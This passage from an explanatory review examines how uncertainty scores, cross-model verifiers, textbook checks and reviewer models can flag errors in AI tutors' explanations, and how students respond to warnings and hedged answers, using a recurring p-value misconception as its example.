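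These errors matter especially for learners, because students may already have heard a misconception that is common enough to enter a model's training text. In Li and colleagues' interviews, some learners said they checked an answer only if it conflicted with what they knew. A student who already believes the 3% misconception would see no conflict. Asking the model again would produce the same answer, so a flag based on semantic entropy would not appear. The student would become more certain of the misconception, whereas a wrong answer from a less consistent model might have led them to question it.

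### Errors that build on earlier errors

A long explanation can contain another kind of confident error, one that follows naturally from what the model has already written. After writing that the null hypothesis has a 3% chance of being true, a model may add, "so you can be 97% sure that the method works." That conclusion is false, but if the software resampled only that part and kept the earlier text, the model would probably write much the same thing again.

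Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, studied whether false claims tend to follow one another in long factual answers from small Qwen3 models. A Claude model with web search judged whether each claim was supported. A claim was 1.08 times as likely to be false after a false claim as after a true one in the smallest model, which has 0.6 billion parameters, and 1.71 times as likely in the 8-billion-parameter model. Difficult topics could produce runs of errors without one causing the next, but the pattern also held within answers that mixed true and false claims.

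Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first false claim in a run, and there were nearly four times as many of these follow-on claims. If semantic entropy also falls for true claims later in an answer, follow-on errors may be easier to distinguish from true claims than these figures suggest. The models were small and ran without reasoning, and nobody had yet spot-checked the Claude model's verdicts by hand.

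In a tutor, sampling complete explanations from the original question would be safer than rechecking one sentence at a time. The first false claim might then change from sample to sample and expose other false claims that depend on it. Chakrabarti argues that a detector needs evidence from outside the model to catch errors that persist across samples.

### A probe on a second model

That evidence can come from another model. Tan and colleagues noticed that different models seldom shared self-consistent errors. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made such an error, only 9.6% led Llama 3.1 70B to make the same error consistently. They used this in a cross-model probe:

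1. The first model answers the question, and a probe on its activations gives the answer an error score.
2. A second model, the verifier, reads the question and the answer.
3. A second probe, trained on the verifier's activations, gives its own error score.
4. The software takes a weighted average of the two scores.

If the first probe scores the 3% misconception at 0.2 and the second scores it at 0.8, equal weights give a combined score of 0.5. The researchers chose the weights that worked best on a separate batch of marked answers.

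The second probe raised the AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B's self-consistent errors on science questions from 0.79 to 0.87, and for Qwen2.5 14B's on trivia from 0.85 to 0.93. This takes much less computation than sampling because the verifier processes the answer once and generates no text.

When the verifier was large, the answering model's own probe added little. When Qwen2.5 72B checked answers by Qwen2.5 7B, the best weighting gave no weight to the smaller model's probe, and the AUROC was 0.87. A study app without access to a commercial model's activations could therefore pass the text of each answer to an open verifier on its own server. However, the published results cover short factual answers, not explanations.

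### Disagreement between models

Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, proposed a method that needs only text. They call it total uncertainty, and it takes four steps:

1. Sample answers from the model that the student is using and from several models of similar ability.
2. Score how similar in meaning each pair of answers is.
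3. Subtract the average similarity among the first model's own answers from 1. This is its disagreement with itself.
4. Subtract the average similarity between its answers and the other models' answers from 1. This is the total uncertainty.

The difference between the total uncertainty and a model's disagreement with itself is the extra uncertainty from relying on that one model. Suppose every answer from the student's model contains the 3% misconception, so its disagreement with itself is 0. Two of four other models give the same answer (similarity 1), and two give the right definition (similarity 0.2). The average similarity is 0.6, so the total uncertainty is 0.4, which might be enough to flag the answer. If all four models shared the misconception, the total would also be 0.

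The main experiments used five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters from different companies. According to MIT News' *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models*, more complex ways of choosing models were also tried, but simply using models from different companies worked best. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers drew two answers from each of the five models for total uncertainty and ten answers from a single model for self-disagreement.

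Total uncertainty had a higher average AUROC on all ten tasks. The gains were largest on questions that combine several facts (0.15), questions within a conversation (0.14) and translation (0.13). On a separate set of short factual questions, the AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both now old models. Among the 5% of answers that a model repeated most consistently, the other models' answers differed more from the wrong answers than from the right ones, so the method catches some repeated errors.

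Total uncertainty brought only a small gain on TruthfulQA. It did better than self-disagreement alone on average over all possible cut-offs, but when the system declined the most doubtful fifth of the questions, 73% of the remaining answers were right, compared with 75% for self-disagreement alone. Hamidieh and colleagues suggest that the questions have many acceptable answers, so models can disagree without any of them being wrong. Shared misconceptions could also limit the gain, since they lead models to give similar wrong answers. Explanations pose both problems, because good ones differ in content and bad ones may repeat the same popular mistake.

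### When models share an error

Comparing answers from different models helps catch errors only if the models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they often chose the same wrong option. This was more common for models from the same developer and for more accurate models, so the problem may grow as models improve.

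In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Ding also found shared errors between models from different companies. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 of 46 science questions, and they chose the same wrong option on 10 of them. Each model's general preference for certain options would produce about 5 such matches.

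These results aren't directly comparable with the 9.6% overlap that Tan and colleagues found, because the measures differ. The 9.6% is the share of one model's repeated errors that a second, much larger model also repeated, so it is low partly because the larger model got many of the questions right. The 87% covers only models that were wrong, and they had just a few wrong options to choose from. The type of question probably matters too. Models that don't know a person's birthday can guess any of hundreds of dates, but models that misunderstand p-values are likely to make the same common mistake.

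A verifier from another company is therefore only a partial safeguard. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs drawn from 15 open models, with each model judging the same true and false claims. If the two models accept shares p₁ and p₂ of the false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share that both accept is

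p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, they would both accept the same 4% of false claims. With a correlation of 0.36, the average the researchers found within model families for one type of probe, this overlap would rise to about 9.8%. Using models from different families lowers the correlation to 0.26 and the overlap to about 8.2%. Halving each model's error rate would reduce the overlap more, to about 4.2% even at the higher correlation.

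The measured benefit of mixing families was similarly small. With that type of probe, both models in a mixed-family pair accepted 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% for same-family pairs. With another type, mixed pairs did slightly worse, at 8.9% against 8.4%. A developer choosing a verifier should therefore give more weight to its accuracy in the subject than to who made it. This also fits Tan and colleagues' finding that the largest verifiers contributed most.

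Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to find some shared errors without an answer key. The software gives two models a claim and its opposite separately, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. But the test misses errors when the models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and found that all of them failed the same 17 of 330 competition maths problems (5.2%). Neither voting nor any other method that picks one of the models' answers could get those problems right. The models didn't necessarily give the same wrong answer, so disagreement between them could still have flagged the errors. Some failures may also reflect faults in the answer key or the automatic marking.

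### Checking against a textbook

Software could check the model's explanation against a textbook, whose definition of a p-value doesn't depend on how confident the model is. It would split the explanation into claims, find the relevant passage for each one, and judge whether the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or doesn't address it. In the fixed version of the p-value example, the semantic entropy is 0, but the textbook's definition contradicts all ten answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* similarly concludes that further gains in reliability have to come from better models or from grounding answers in sources, not from agreement between models.

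A language model that checks an explanation against a textbook may misread the passage or fail to see that a differently worded claim means the same thing, much as GPT-4 misjudged some answers in the Munich exam despite having the solutions. A tutor could instead show the textbook's definition next to the model's explanation so that the student has a right answer to compare with, though a beginner might not notice that the two definitions differ.

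The source also has to be right, because a textbook that contains the 3% misconception would make the problem worse. A good explanation often contains examples that appear in no textbook, such as the 1,000 revision methods. The software can check the arithmetic in such an example with a calculator, but a teacher may have to judge whether the example illustrates the right idea.

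## Turning an uncertainty score into a flag on an explanation

An explanation of p-values might make a dozen claims, eleven of them right. A single score for the whole text can't show the student which claim is doubtful, and one wrong claim barely changes an average over all twelve. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) calls a single score for a long answer "both impractical and undesirable" for this reason. Most methods for long answers split the text into claims and score each one.

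### Scoring each claim

An obvious way to score a sentence is to have the model rewrite it several times, given the text before it, and measure how much the versions differ. Farquhar and colleagues rejected this because the versions often cover different things. In a biography, one version might describe the person's family and the next their profession. The model may know both facts and be undecided only about which to mention first. Their method for paragraphs uses questions instead:

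1. A language model lists the factual claims in the paragraph.
2. For each claim, a model writes six questions that the claim could answer, without giving the answer away.
3. The original model answers each question three times, in as few words as possible.
4. The software computes the semantic entropy of the three answers together with the original claim.
5. The average over the six questions is the claim's doubt score.

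Suppose the claim is "A p-value is the chance that the null hypothesis is true", and one of six questions about it is "What is a p-value the probability of?" Two of the three new answers give the right definition and one repeats the misconception. Counting the original claim, each meaning appears twice, so the semantic entropy is ln 2 ≈ 0.69, half the maximum of ln 4 ≈ 1.39. If the model always answers each of the other five questions the same way, the average drops to 0.12. Farquhar and colleagues report that poorly targeted questions were the main source of errors.

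The researchers tested the method on GPT-4's biographies of 21 people who had a Wikipedia page but little detailed coverage elsewhere. They checked the 150 claims in the biographies by hand and found that 45 were wrong. Semantic entropy separated right claims from wrong ones better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true, and better than a version of P(True). But when the software discarded more than a fifth of the claims, starting with the most doubtful, P(True) left slightly fewer errors among the rest. The choice of little-known people also favours semantic entropy, because guesses about them probably vary more than a tutor's mistakes about textbook concepts.

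Each question in this test included the text written so far, so an early false claim could influence the answers meant to check a later one. *IUQ* (2026) avoids this by asking about each claim separately from the original text.

Newer tests have been less favorable to the question method. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, compared it with a simpler method, similar to SelfCheckGPT, that checks each claim against ten other full answers. They tested both methods with five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, on biographies and a new set of 400 questions about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the five models for the best version of each method.

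| Method | Biographies | Science and geography |
|---|---|---|
| Compare each claim with ten other answers | 0.72–0.79 | 0.67–0.72 |
| Ask questions about each claim | 0.62–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Score whole sentences instead of claims | 0.65–0.72 | 0.57–0.67 |

Bouchard and colleagues blame the small size of the claims. Their software split answers into claims such as "Katherine Ryan was an actor". The question "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" has several right answers, because she is also a comedian and a writer, so varied answers don't indicate an error. The question "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" contains the answer. Farquhar and colleagues used larger claims, which may be why they had better results. A statistics tutor would have the same problem if it checked the claim "A satisfaction rating is an ordinal variable" by asking "What is an example of an ordinal variable?", which also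 has several right answers.

Comparing claims with other full answers can make a correct but unusual example, such as the 1,000 revision methods, look doubtful because the other explanations wouldn't contain it. But this takes less computation than the question method. The answers averaged about 25 claims, so the question method needed about 150 short extra answers per original answer. The comparison method used ten long ones, and five would have worked nearly as well. A model that outputs a confidence score for each claim as it writes would need no extra answers, and *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) describes a way to train one.

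The more claims the software scores, the more likely it is to raise a false alarm. If it wrongly flags 10% of correct claims, independently of one another, an explanation with 25 correct claims has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.9²⁵). A system that flagged the whole explanation whenever one claim looked doubtful would therefore flag nearly every explanation of that length. Bouchard and colleagues found that the lowest claim score was a worse guide to an answer's overall accuracy than the average score, but they suggest using the lowest score where any unsupported claim matters. This applies when a student asks for a definition, because 24 other correct claims don't make up for a wrong definition.

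### When one claim depends on another

Biographical claims are mostly independent, but the steps of a calculation or proof are not. The calculation about the 1,000 revision methods has four steps:

1. Of the 1,000 methods, 900 do nothing.
2. By luck, 3% of those 900, or 27, appear to work.
3. Of the 100 methods that do work, 70 appear to work.
4. So 27 of the 97 apparent successes, or 28%, are useless.

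Suppose the model takes 3% of all 1,000 methods in step 2 and gets 30. Step 4 then becomes "30 of the 100 apparent successes, or 30%, are useless". Step 4 divides correctly but uses the wrong number from step 2. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (2025) calls this an accumulation error, a step that is valid in itself but rests on a false premise. Software that checks each step in isolation would pass step 4, while software that compares the steps with other solutions would probably flag both steps, although the student needs to fix only step 2.

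It isn't even clear how to mark step 4 when testing a detector. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) treats the correctness of steps after the first mistake as undefined and discards them. *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (2026) instead tests whether the first mistake is among the 10% or 20% of steps that a method rates most uncertain. A method based on repeated answers usually did poorly because it also flagged the later steps.

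The first step that looks wrong may come several steps after the actual mistake, a point *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) makes about maths and medical reasoning. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) similarly found that errors often appeared early and spread through steps that followed sensibly from one another, though it studied a single small model on competition maths.

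A display can distinguish a mistake from its consequences. The interface in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) marks later steps as "polluted" when they inherit an earlier error. One participant used it on a 97-step solution and found that a borrowing mistake in the arithmetic had led to an impossible value later. A student who saw step 2 marked as doubtful and step 4 marked as dependent on it would know to check step 2 first.

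Deleting doubtful claims can also remove a step that later steps depend on. Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, give the example of a problem about points on a line, where the solution finds two expressions for the slope and sets them equal. A filter that scored each claim separately removed the false claims at the end, but it also removed the second expression for the slope, which was true. The next step still set the two expressions equal, so a reader could no longer follow it.

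One method keeps a step in a solution only if the steps it relies on also remain. GPT-4 splits the solution into claims, and GPT-4o lists which earlier claims each one relies on. The software scores each claim by how rarely it appears in five other solutions, removes those that score above a threshold, and then removes any claim that relies on a removed one. GPT-4o had trouble listing these links in long solutions with many claims, where a student would need the most help.

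### What a conformal guarantee promises

Rubin-Toles and colleagues chose their threshold by conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses marked examples to keep the error rate on new examples below a chosen limit. People mark a batch of solutions, and the software finds how strict the filter must be for the remaining steps to be sound in, say, 90% of the solutions, with a small correction for batch size. The same threshold then gives at least a 90% chance that the next filtered solution will be sound. This guarantee requires the new problem to be exchangeable with the marked ones, which roughly means that it comes from the same mix of problems.

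On competition maths, the filter reached 90% while keeping nearly 80% of the claims, and 85% while keeping nearly 90%. But the guarantee doesn't cover completeness, so a solution that stops early can pass. At the 90% limit, only 64% of the error-free outputs contained a correct final answer. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) develops the approach for self-correcting scientific text.

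The 90% is also an average over problems. Suppose four in five of a tutor's questions are easy, and its filtered explanations are sound 97.5% of the time for easy questions and 60% of the time for hard ones. The average is the promised 90%, but a student who asks a hard question has a 40% chance of getting a faulty explanation.

A different conformal method sounds closer to what a tutor needs. Li and Huai (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models*, offer guarantees for the explanations that models give with their answers to medical questions. But they define an explanation as the set of words in the question that are essential to the answer. The model gives every word in the question an importance score from 0 to 1, and the software selects the words that score above a threshold. Human annotators have marked the words they consider essential,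 and the loss for one question is the share of these that the software missed:

loss = 1 − (marked words selected ÷ all marked words)

For a chosen risk level α and n marked examples, the software selects as few words as it can while keeping the average loss on those examples at or below α − (1 − α)/n. Li and Huai prove that the expected loss on a new question is then at most α, again provided the question is exchangeable with the examples.

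Li and Huai tested α = 0.45 and α = 0.8, which guarantee that the selected words include, on average, at least 55% and 20% of the words annotators marked. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the measured loss on one set of clinical cases was 0.44, just under the 0.45 limit. For a question about a knee injury, the software selected six words, and four of them ("lateral", "knee", "tackled" and "twisting") matched the annotators' choices. On another set, it selected about three words per question at α = 0.45. Li and Huai describe the selected words as correct explanations, but the guarantee applies only to the share of marked words they include.

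Suppose a student asks, "A study of a new revision method reports p = 0.03. What does this mean?" The essential words are probably "p = 0.03". An explanation that defines the p-value correctly relies on them, and so does one that reverses the definition. The software could select every marked word in both cases, with a loss of 0, because the method doesn't check what the model writes about those words. The guarantee also limits only the average loss, so full coverage of the marked words in one question can make up for almost none in another. It holds even if the importance scores are useless, because the software can always meet the limit by selecting more of the question.

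### How many flags are deserved

To see what a flag would mean in practice, suppose a tutor writes 1,000 explanations and 50 are wrong. Its detector has an AUROC of 0.79, the average for semantic entropy on single-sentence answers in Farquhar and colleagues' tests. Suppose also that the doubt scores of right and wrong explanations follow two bell curves of equal width, with their centres d standard deviations apart. Then

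AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. An AUROC of 0.79 corresponds to d ≈ 1.14. A balanced threshold halfway between the centres catches Φ(0.57) ≈ 72% of the wrong explanations and flags the remaining 28% of the right ones by mistake.

The detector therefore catches 36 of the 50 wrong explanations, misses 14, and wrongly flags 266 of the 950 right ones. The flags are still informative, since 36 of the 302 flagged explanations (12%) are wrong, compared with 2% of the others. But most flags are false alarms because only 5% of the explanations were wrong to begin with. Similarly, a p-value of 0.03 doesn't mean a 3% chance of error, because that chance also depends on how common errors are.

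A designer can raise the threshold to get fewer false alarms, but the detector will then miss more errors.

| Threshold | Errors caught | Errors missed | False alarms | Flags that are deserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, catching 90% of errors | 45 | 5 | 528 | 8% |
| Balanced | 36 | 14 | 266 | 12% |
| High, flagging 10% of right explanations | 22 | 28 | 95 | 19% |
| Very high, flagging 1% of right explanations | 6 | 44 | 10 | 38% |

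The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. At the balanced threshold the two bell curves have the same height, so an explanation with exactly that score has the average 5% chance of being wrong. Flagging it makes sense only if a missed error does at least 19 times as much harm as a false alarm (95/5). That may be true of a misconception that a student will carry into later lessons, but probably not of an arithmetic slip.

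The share of flags that are deserved also falls as models improve. With the same detector and the balanced threshold, about 52% of flags would be deserved if 30% of the material were wrong, as in the biography test. If only 1% were wrong, 1,000 explanations would produce about seven true flags and 277 false alarms, so one flag in forty would be deserved. A detector that looks useful in a study with many errors can therefore raise mostly false alarms in a good tutor. If 5% of explanations were wrong, a detector with a balanced threshold would have to catch 95% of errors and flag only 5% of right explanations for half its flags to be deserved. That requires an AUROC of about 0.99.

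Real scores don't follow neat bell curves, and the figures are probably optimistic for explanations. An AUROC of 0.70 is in the middle of the range that Bouchard and colleagues' best method achieved on science and geography. At that level, the balanced threshold would catch 32 errors and raise about 340 false alarms. Semantic entropy also can't single out the errors that a model repeats every time, although the bell curves imply that a low enough threshold will catch any error.

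### Tests on exam questions and tutor feedback

Susanto, Pranawiyana and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting LLM Correctness in Prosthodontics Using Metadata and Hallucination Signals*, tested flags on an exam for dentists training to fit crowns, dentures and implants. They asked GPT-4o and OSS-120B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, 98 multiple-choice questions five times each and took each model's majority answer. A simple predictor then used the token probability of the chosen letter and the agreement among the five attempts to estimate whether that answer was right. The researchers trained it on 97 questions at a time and tested it on the one left out.

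The paper reports precision and recall for answers the predictor accepted, but the numbers of flags follow from them.

| Model and order of writing | Wrong answers | Flags | Deserved flags | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-120B, explanation first | 27 | 21 | 14 | 13 |
| GPT-4o, explanation first | 25 | 11 | 8 | 17 |
| GPT-4o, answer first | 23 | 4 | 1 | 22 |

Two-thirds of the flags for OSS-120B were on wrong answers, far more than one in eight, but more than a quarter of its answers were wrong. If only 5% had been wrong, and the predictor still caught 52% of wrong answers and flagged 10% of right ones, about 22% of its flags would have been on wrong answers. The predictor also seems to work better when the explanation comes before the answer. For GPT-4o, its AUROC was 0.82 in that order and 0.48, no better than guessing, when the answer came first. Both figures are rough because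 each is based on about 25 wrong answers.

The predictor's target was the chosen letter, but a student would also read the explanation. Susanto and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to compare each explanation with an expert-checked reference paragraph and identify contradictions, unsupported claims that changed the main point, and reasons that didn't support the chosen answer. Neither agreement nor token probability predicted which explanations had these faults.

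When the researchers added Gemini's verdicts about the faults, the predictor for OSS-120B caught 22 of the 27 errors instead of 14, with five false alarms instead of seven. But Gemini had the reference paragraph, which is in effect an answer key, and a tutor usually wouldn't have one.

A second model can also review the text before the student sees it. Qian, Cheng and colleagues (2025) designed such a system, *DeanLLM* (originally "Dean of LLM Tutors"), for feedback on programming and other computer science assignments. A tutor model writes the feedback, and a reviewer model, the "dean", rates it on 16 criteria. Three of these concern hallucinations: whether the feedback contradicts itself, known facts, or the assignment or student's work. The dean then approves the feedback, picks the best of several versions or prompts the tutor model for a new one. Because the dean evaluates the text directly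 instead of using an uncertainty score, it might catch an error that the tutor model makes every time.

The researchers compared several reviewers with human experts, using feedback that eight models had written on artificial assignments modelled on real ones. Cohen's kappa (κ) measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. These are the results for hallucinations:

| Reviewer | Same verdict as the experts | κ |
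|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, no examples | 81% | 0.12 |
| GPT-4.1, trained on 100 marked examples | 81% | 0.36 |
| o3-pro, with examples in the prompt | 86% | 0.43 |
| Human coders, average | 90% | 0.70 |

Plain accuracy is misleading here because most feedback contained no hallucination. In the first row, the κ of 0.12 implies that GPT-4.1 would have matched the experts about 78% of the time by chance. The best model, o3-pro, agreed with the experts much less than the human coders agreed with one another. Its result may also be inflated, because the experts could consult hallucination labels from o3 and o3-pro while choosing their own.

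Qian and colleagues chose the trained GPT-4.1 as their dean because it agreed best with the experts over all 16 criteria. It flagged hallucinations in 1% of the feedback by GPT-4.1, the model it was built on, and in 19.5% of the feedback by the much smaller GPT-4.1 nano. The difference is probably real, but a reviewer may miss mistakes that it would make itself. No students received the feedback, so its effect on learning is unknown.

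### Warn, withhold, regenerate or send to a teacher

Showing the explanation with a warning is the simplest response to a high doubt score. Students still see all 266 correct explanations that the detector flagged by mistake, but they have to work out which flags to take seriously. Whether they can depends on how they react to warnings. Marking a particular claim at least gives them something specific to look up.

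A system that withholds flagged explanations spares the student that decision. In the example of 1,000 explanations, it would lower the error rate among those shown from 5% to 2%, but it would withhold 30% of the explanations, most of them correct. Removing single claims involves a similar trade-off. When Bouchard and colleagues discarded the more doubtful half of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, accuracy rose from 72% to about 90%. For every 100 original claims, they removed about 23 false ones and 27 true ones.

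Developers could instead let the model decide when to abstain. Raj, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning with Caution*, gave four small open models passages with questions and told them to leave the answer blank if the passage didn't contain it. On average, the models left only 53.5% of the unanswerable questions blank, ranging from 31% for Mistral 7B to 75% for Falcon 3 7B. Larger current models may do better, but developers would still need to test whether a model follows the instruction.

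Regenerating flagged explanations can add errors. Suppose a second attempt corrects 60% of the 36 wrong explanations that the detector caught, or about 22. The system also rewrites the 266 right explanations that were flagged. If more than about 8% of those (22/266) came out wrong the second time, students would see more errors than before. That could easily happen, since the detector flagged them because the model's answers varied.

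Filtering a solution before the model's second attempt reduced errors more when the filter accounted for the links between claims. Rubin-Toles and colleagues returned each filtered solution to the model with the original problem and asked it to fill in the gaps. With their strictest filter, the error rate fell from 28% to 10% when the filter accounted for these links, but only to 26% when it ignored them, presumably because the model had to build on steps that no longer made sense. With a looser filter, the difference was smaller, with error rates of 11% and 17% respectively.

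If the software keeps regenerating an explanation until an automatic reviewer approves it, errors that the reviewer can't recognize will tend to get through. A teacher may recognize them, and *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education* (2026) argues that when uncertainty about a particular case is high, a teacher should look more closely. The paper is discussing predictions about students' results, but the same reasoning applies to explanations. But at two minutes each, checking the 302 flagged explanations would take a teacher about ten hours and find 36 errors. With the high threshold in the table, checking the 117 flagged explanations would take just under four hours and find 22 errors. The student would also have to wait for a reply.

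A trial in British classrooms suggests that human review can work when a tutor is already present. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), human tutors supervised LearnLM, Google's model for teaching. Students who received this help later answered the first question of the next unit correctly 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% for students helped by human tutors alone. The plausible range for the difference is −1.4 to +12.4 percentage points, so there may have been no gain. The trial also did not compare supervising every message with reviewing only flagged ones.

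Reviewers also differ in how they use a machine's judgement. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), people judged whether tutors had praised students appropriately, with advice from a language model that was correct up to 88% of the time. Novices became more accurate overall but followed the advice too readily when it was wrong, while experienced tutors often overrode it when it was right. A new teaching assistant might therefore reject sound explanations because the software flagged them, and an experienced teacher might ignore the eighth flag after seven false alarms in a row.

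## How learners respond to warnings and expressed uncertainty

A warning protects a student only if it changes what the student does, for example by prompting them to check the answer in a textbook. Researchers have tested several kinds of warning on learners, but most appeared on every answer, right or wrong. The experiments in which warnings depended on the model's uncertainty mostly involved adults who were not trying to learn a subject.

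### A chatbot that always sounds unsure

In an earlier study by Tiffany Li, statistics learners reported only about 15% of a chatbot's errors. In 2026, Li and colleagues ran another quasi-experiment in a STEM subject to test two changes that might help. One version of their chatbot always expressed uncertainty in words, and another gave shorter answers.

Learners adopted fewer wrong answers from the chatbot that always expressed uncertainty, but the effects on learning were mixed. Li and colleagues concluded that expressions of uncertainty need to be more credible and that learners need a reason to stay engaged with the material when they stop using the chatbot.

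Uncertainty expressed on every answer gives a student no information about which answers are wrong. By Bayes' rule,

P(wrong | hedge) = P(hedge | wrong) × P(wrong) / P(hedge)

If the chatbot hedges every answer, a hedged answer is as likely to be wrong as the average answer. If 50 of 1,000 explanations are wrong, a hedged explanation has a 5% chance of being wrong, compared with 12% for one flagged by the balanced detector in the earlier example. A student who responded to the hedging by rejecting 300 of the explanations at random would, on average, avoid 15 wrong ones and lose 285 right ones.

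Constant hedging can still help a student who thinks the chatbot is never wrong. It may also prompt the student to check answers against a textbook and find the wrong ones. But a student who instead uses the chatbot less loses good explanations along with bad ones, which could explain why the effects on learning were mixed.

The shorter answers helped learners detect errors that involved logical fallacies, but did not lead them to use other resources more. These results are consistent because a reader can find a fallacy by following the argument, without consulting another source. Suppose a chatbot describes 3% as the chance of the data if the null hypothesis is true, and later as the chance that the null hypothesis is true. A student is more likely to notice the switch if the two sentences are close together. If the chatbot gives only the wrong definition, even in a short answer, the student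 needs another source to discover the mistake.

### A warning about a tutor that made no errors

In the autumn of 2025, Nagashima and colleagues tested a general warning with 252 seventh-graders at a school in Tokyo. The students practised systems of linear equations with a computer tutor in which a cartoon fox gave hints and feedback. The hints and feedback came from fixed rules, not a language model, and contained no errors.

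A pop-up message appeared three times, once for each new solution method. For 12 randomly chosen students in each of seven classes, it warned that "Maddox can make mistakes" and asked them to think critically about the guidance. The other students saw "Please read Maddox's messages carefully!" Both messages asked students to pay attention, so the comparison isolates the effect of mentioning mistakes.

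| Average per step | Warned | Not warned | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hint requests | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.02 |
| Error rate | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Time spent | 1.60 | 1.36 | 0.39 |

Students who had read that Maddox made mistakes asked for more of his hints, by about a third of a standard deviation. Nagashima and colleagues suggest that these students may have wanted to clarify guidance they doubted, or that the warning may have made them less sure of their own work. They also note that asking for more help doesn't necessarily mean thinking more carefully, since students sometimes overuse hints.

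Asking Maddox again was harmless because every hint was right. With a language model that repeats a misconception, asking again would give the student the wrong explanation twice. Class cancellations kept many students from taking the planned follow-up test, and Nagashima and colleagues did not report its results. The experiment therefore shows that a warning can change how often students ask for help, but it does not show whether they learn more.

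### A disclaimer on every reply

Bo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, gave a tutor based on GPT-4 to 199 students in a university database course in Canada. The students answered a difficult question with several options on their own, then revised their answers with help from the tutor, which made mistakes. For some students, chosen at random, the tutor ended each reply with a reminder such as "Remember to double-check your analysis for accuracy."

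The tutor often gave poor explanations for this question, and students lost an average of 0.10 marks out of 1 when they revised their answers, but their confidence rose by almost one point on a seven-point scale. Students who saw the disclaimers lost 0.05 marks, compared with 0.14 for the others (p = 0.06). They also made slightly fewer changes to their answers (1.04 compared with 1.26), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

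Bo and colleagues describe this as improved performance, but it is only weak evidence that the disclaimers limited a loss. They add that the effect may wear off as students get used to the message. Students who saw the disclaimers wrote longer messages, averaging 26 words compared with 22, perhaps because they explained their questions more carefully. The marks came from a question that students answered with the tutor available, so they don't measure what students could do later without it.

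No student mentioned the disclaimers in their comments. Several asked for more specific information, including citations to course material and a percentage confidence for each answer. Some didn't want to be responsible for checking answers at all, and one wanted a guarantee that any mistakes would count against the tutor, not the student.

### Warnings that follow the model's uncertainty

A confidence percentage for each answer could help students decide which ones to check, if it is lower for wrong answers. The disclaimers and constant hedging in these studies with learners did not vary in this way. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested displays that did, on 192 American adults with university degrees. None worked in medicine, so they resembled students in having to judge medical answers without much knowledge of the subject.

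Each participant answered eight difficult questions with help from GPT-4o mini, which was right on four and wrong on four. They could follow links or search the web before deciding. One group saw no uncertainty estimates. The second group saw a single percentage that the model generated for its whole answer. The third saw a diagram of the model's argument with a percentage for each step, and the fourth saw doubtful words shaded in red based on token probabilities.

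| Display | Agreed with the model | Correct answers | Confidence in own answers (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| One score for the answer | 65.7% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| A score for each step | 66.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Doubtful words in red | 73.0% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

None of the displays significantly changed how many questions people got right. The red words made people agree with the model about six percentage points more often, whether it was right or wrong, so they trusted it more without getting better at recognizing its errors. Perhaps they assumed the words not in red were reliable. The shading was also a poor guide to errors, since token probabilities reflect doubt about wording as well as facts.

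Uncertainty scores for each step made people less confident in their own answers, but also less likely to check. People who saw the scores searched the web on 24.7% of questions, compared with 34.2% for those who did not, and clicked fewer links. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram was clear enough for people to judge the answer without outside sources. Even if it was, it did not make their answers more accurate. A similar diagram in a statistics tutor might keep students from opening the textbook that would correct the 3% misconception.

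The researchers wanted to test what models typically produce, including overconfidence in wrong answers, so they did not select answers with good uncertainty estimates. Better estimates might have helped more. Other experiments with highlighted words have had different results. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes two in its review of earlier work. In one, highlights helped people catch errors. In the other, they reduced overreliance but often took people more time, and they did not reliably improve appropriate reliance, which means accepting right answers as well as rejecting wrong ones.

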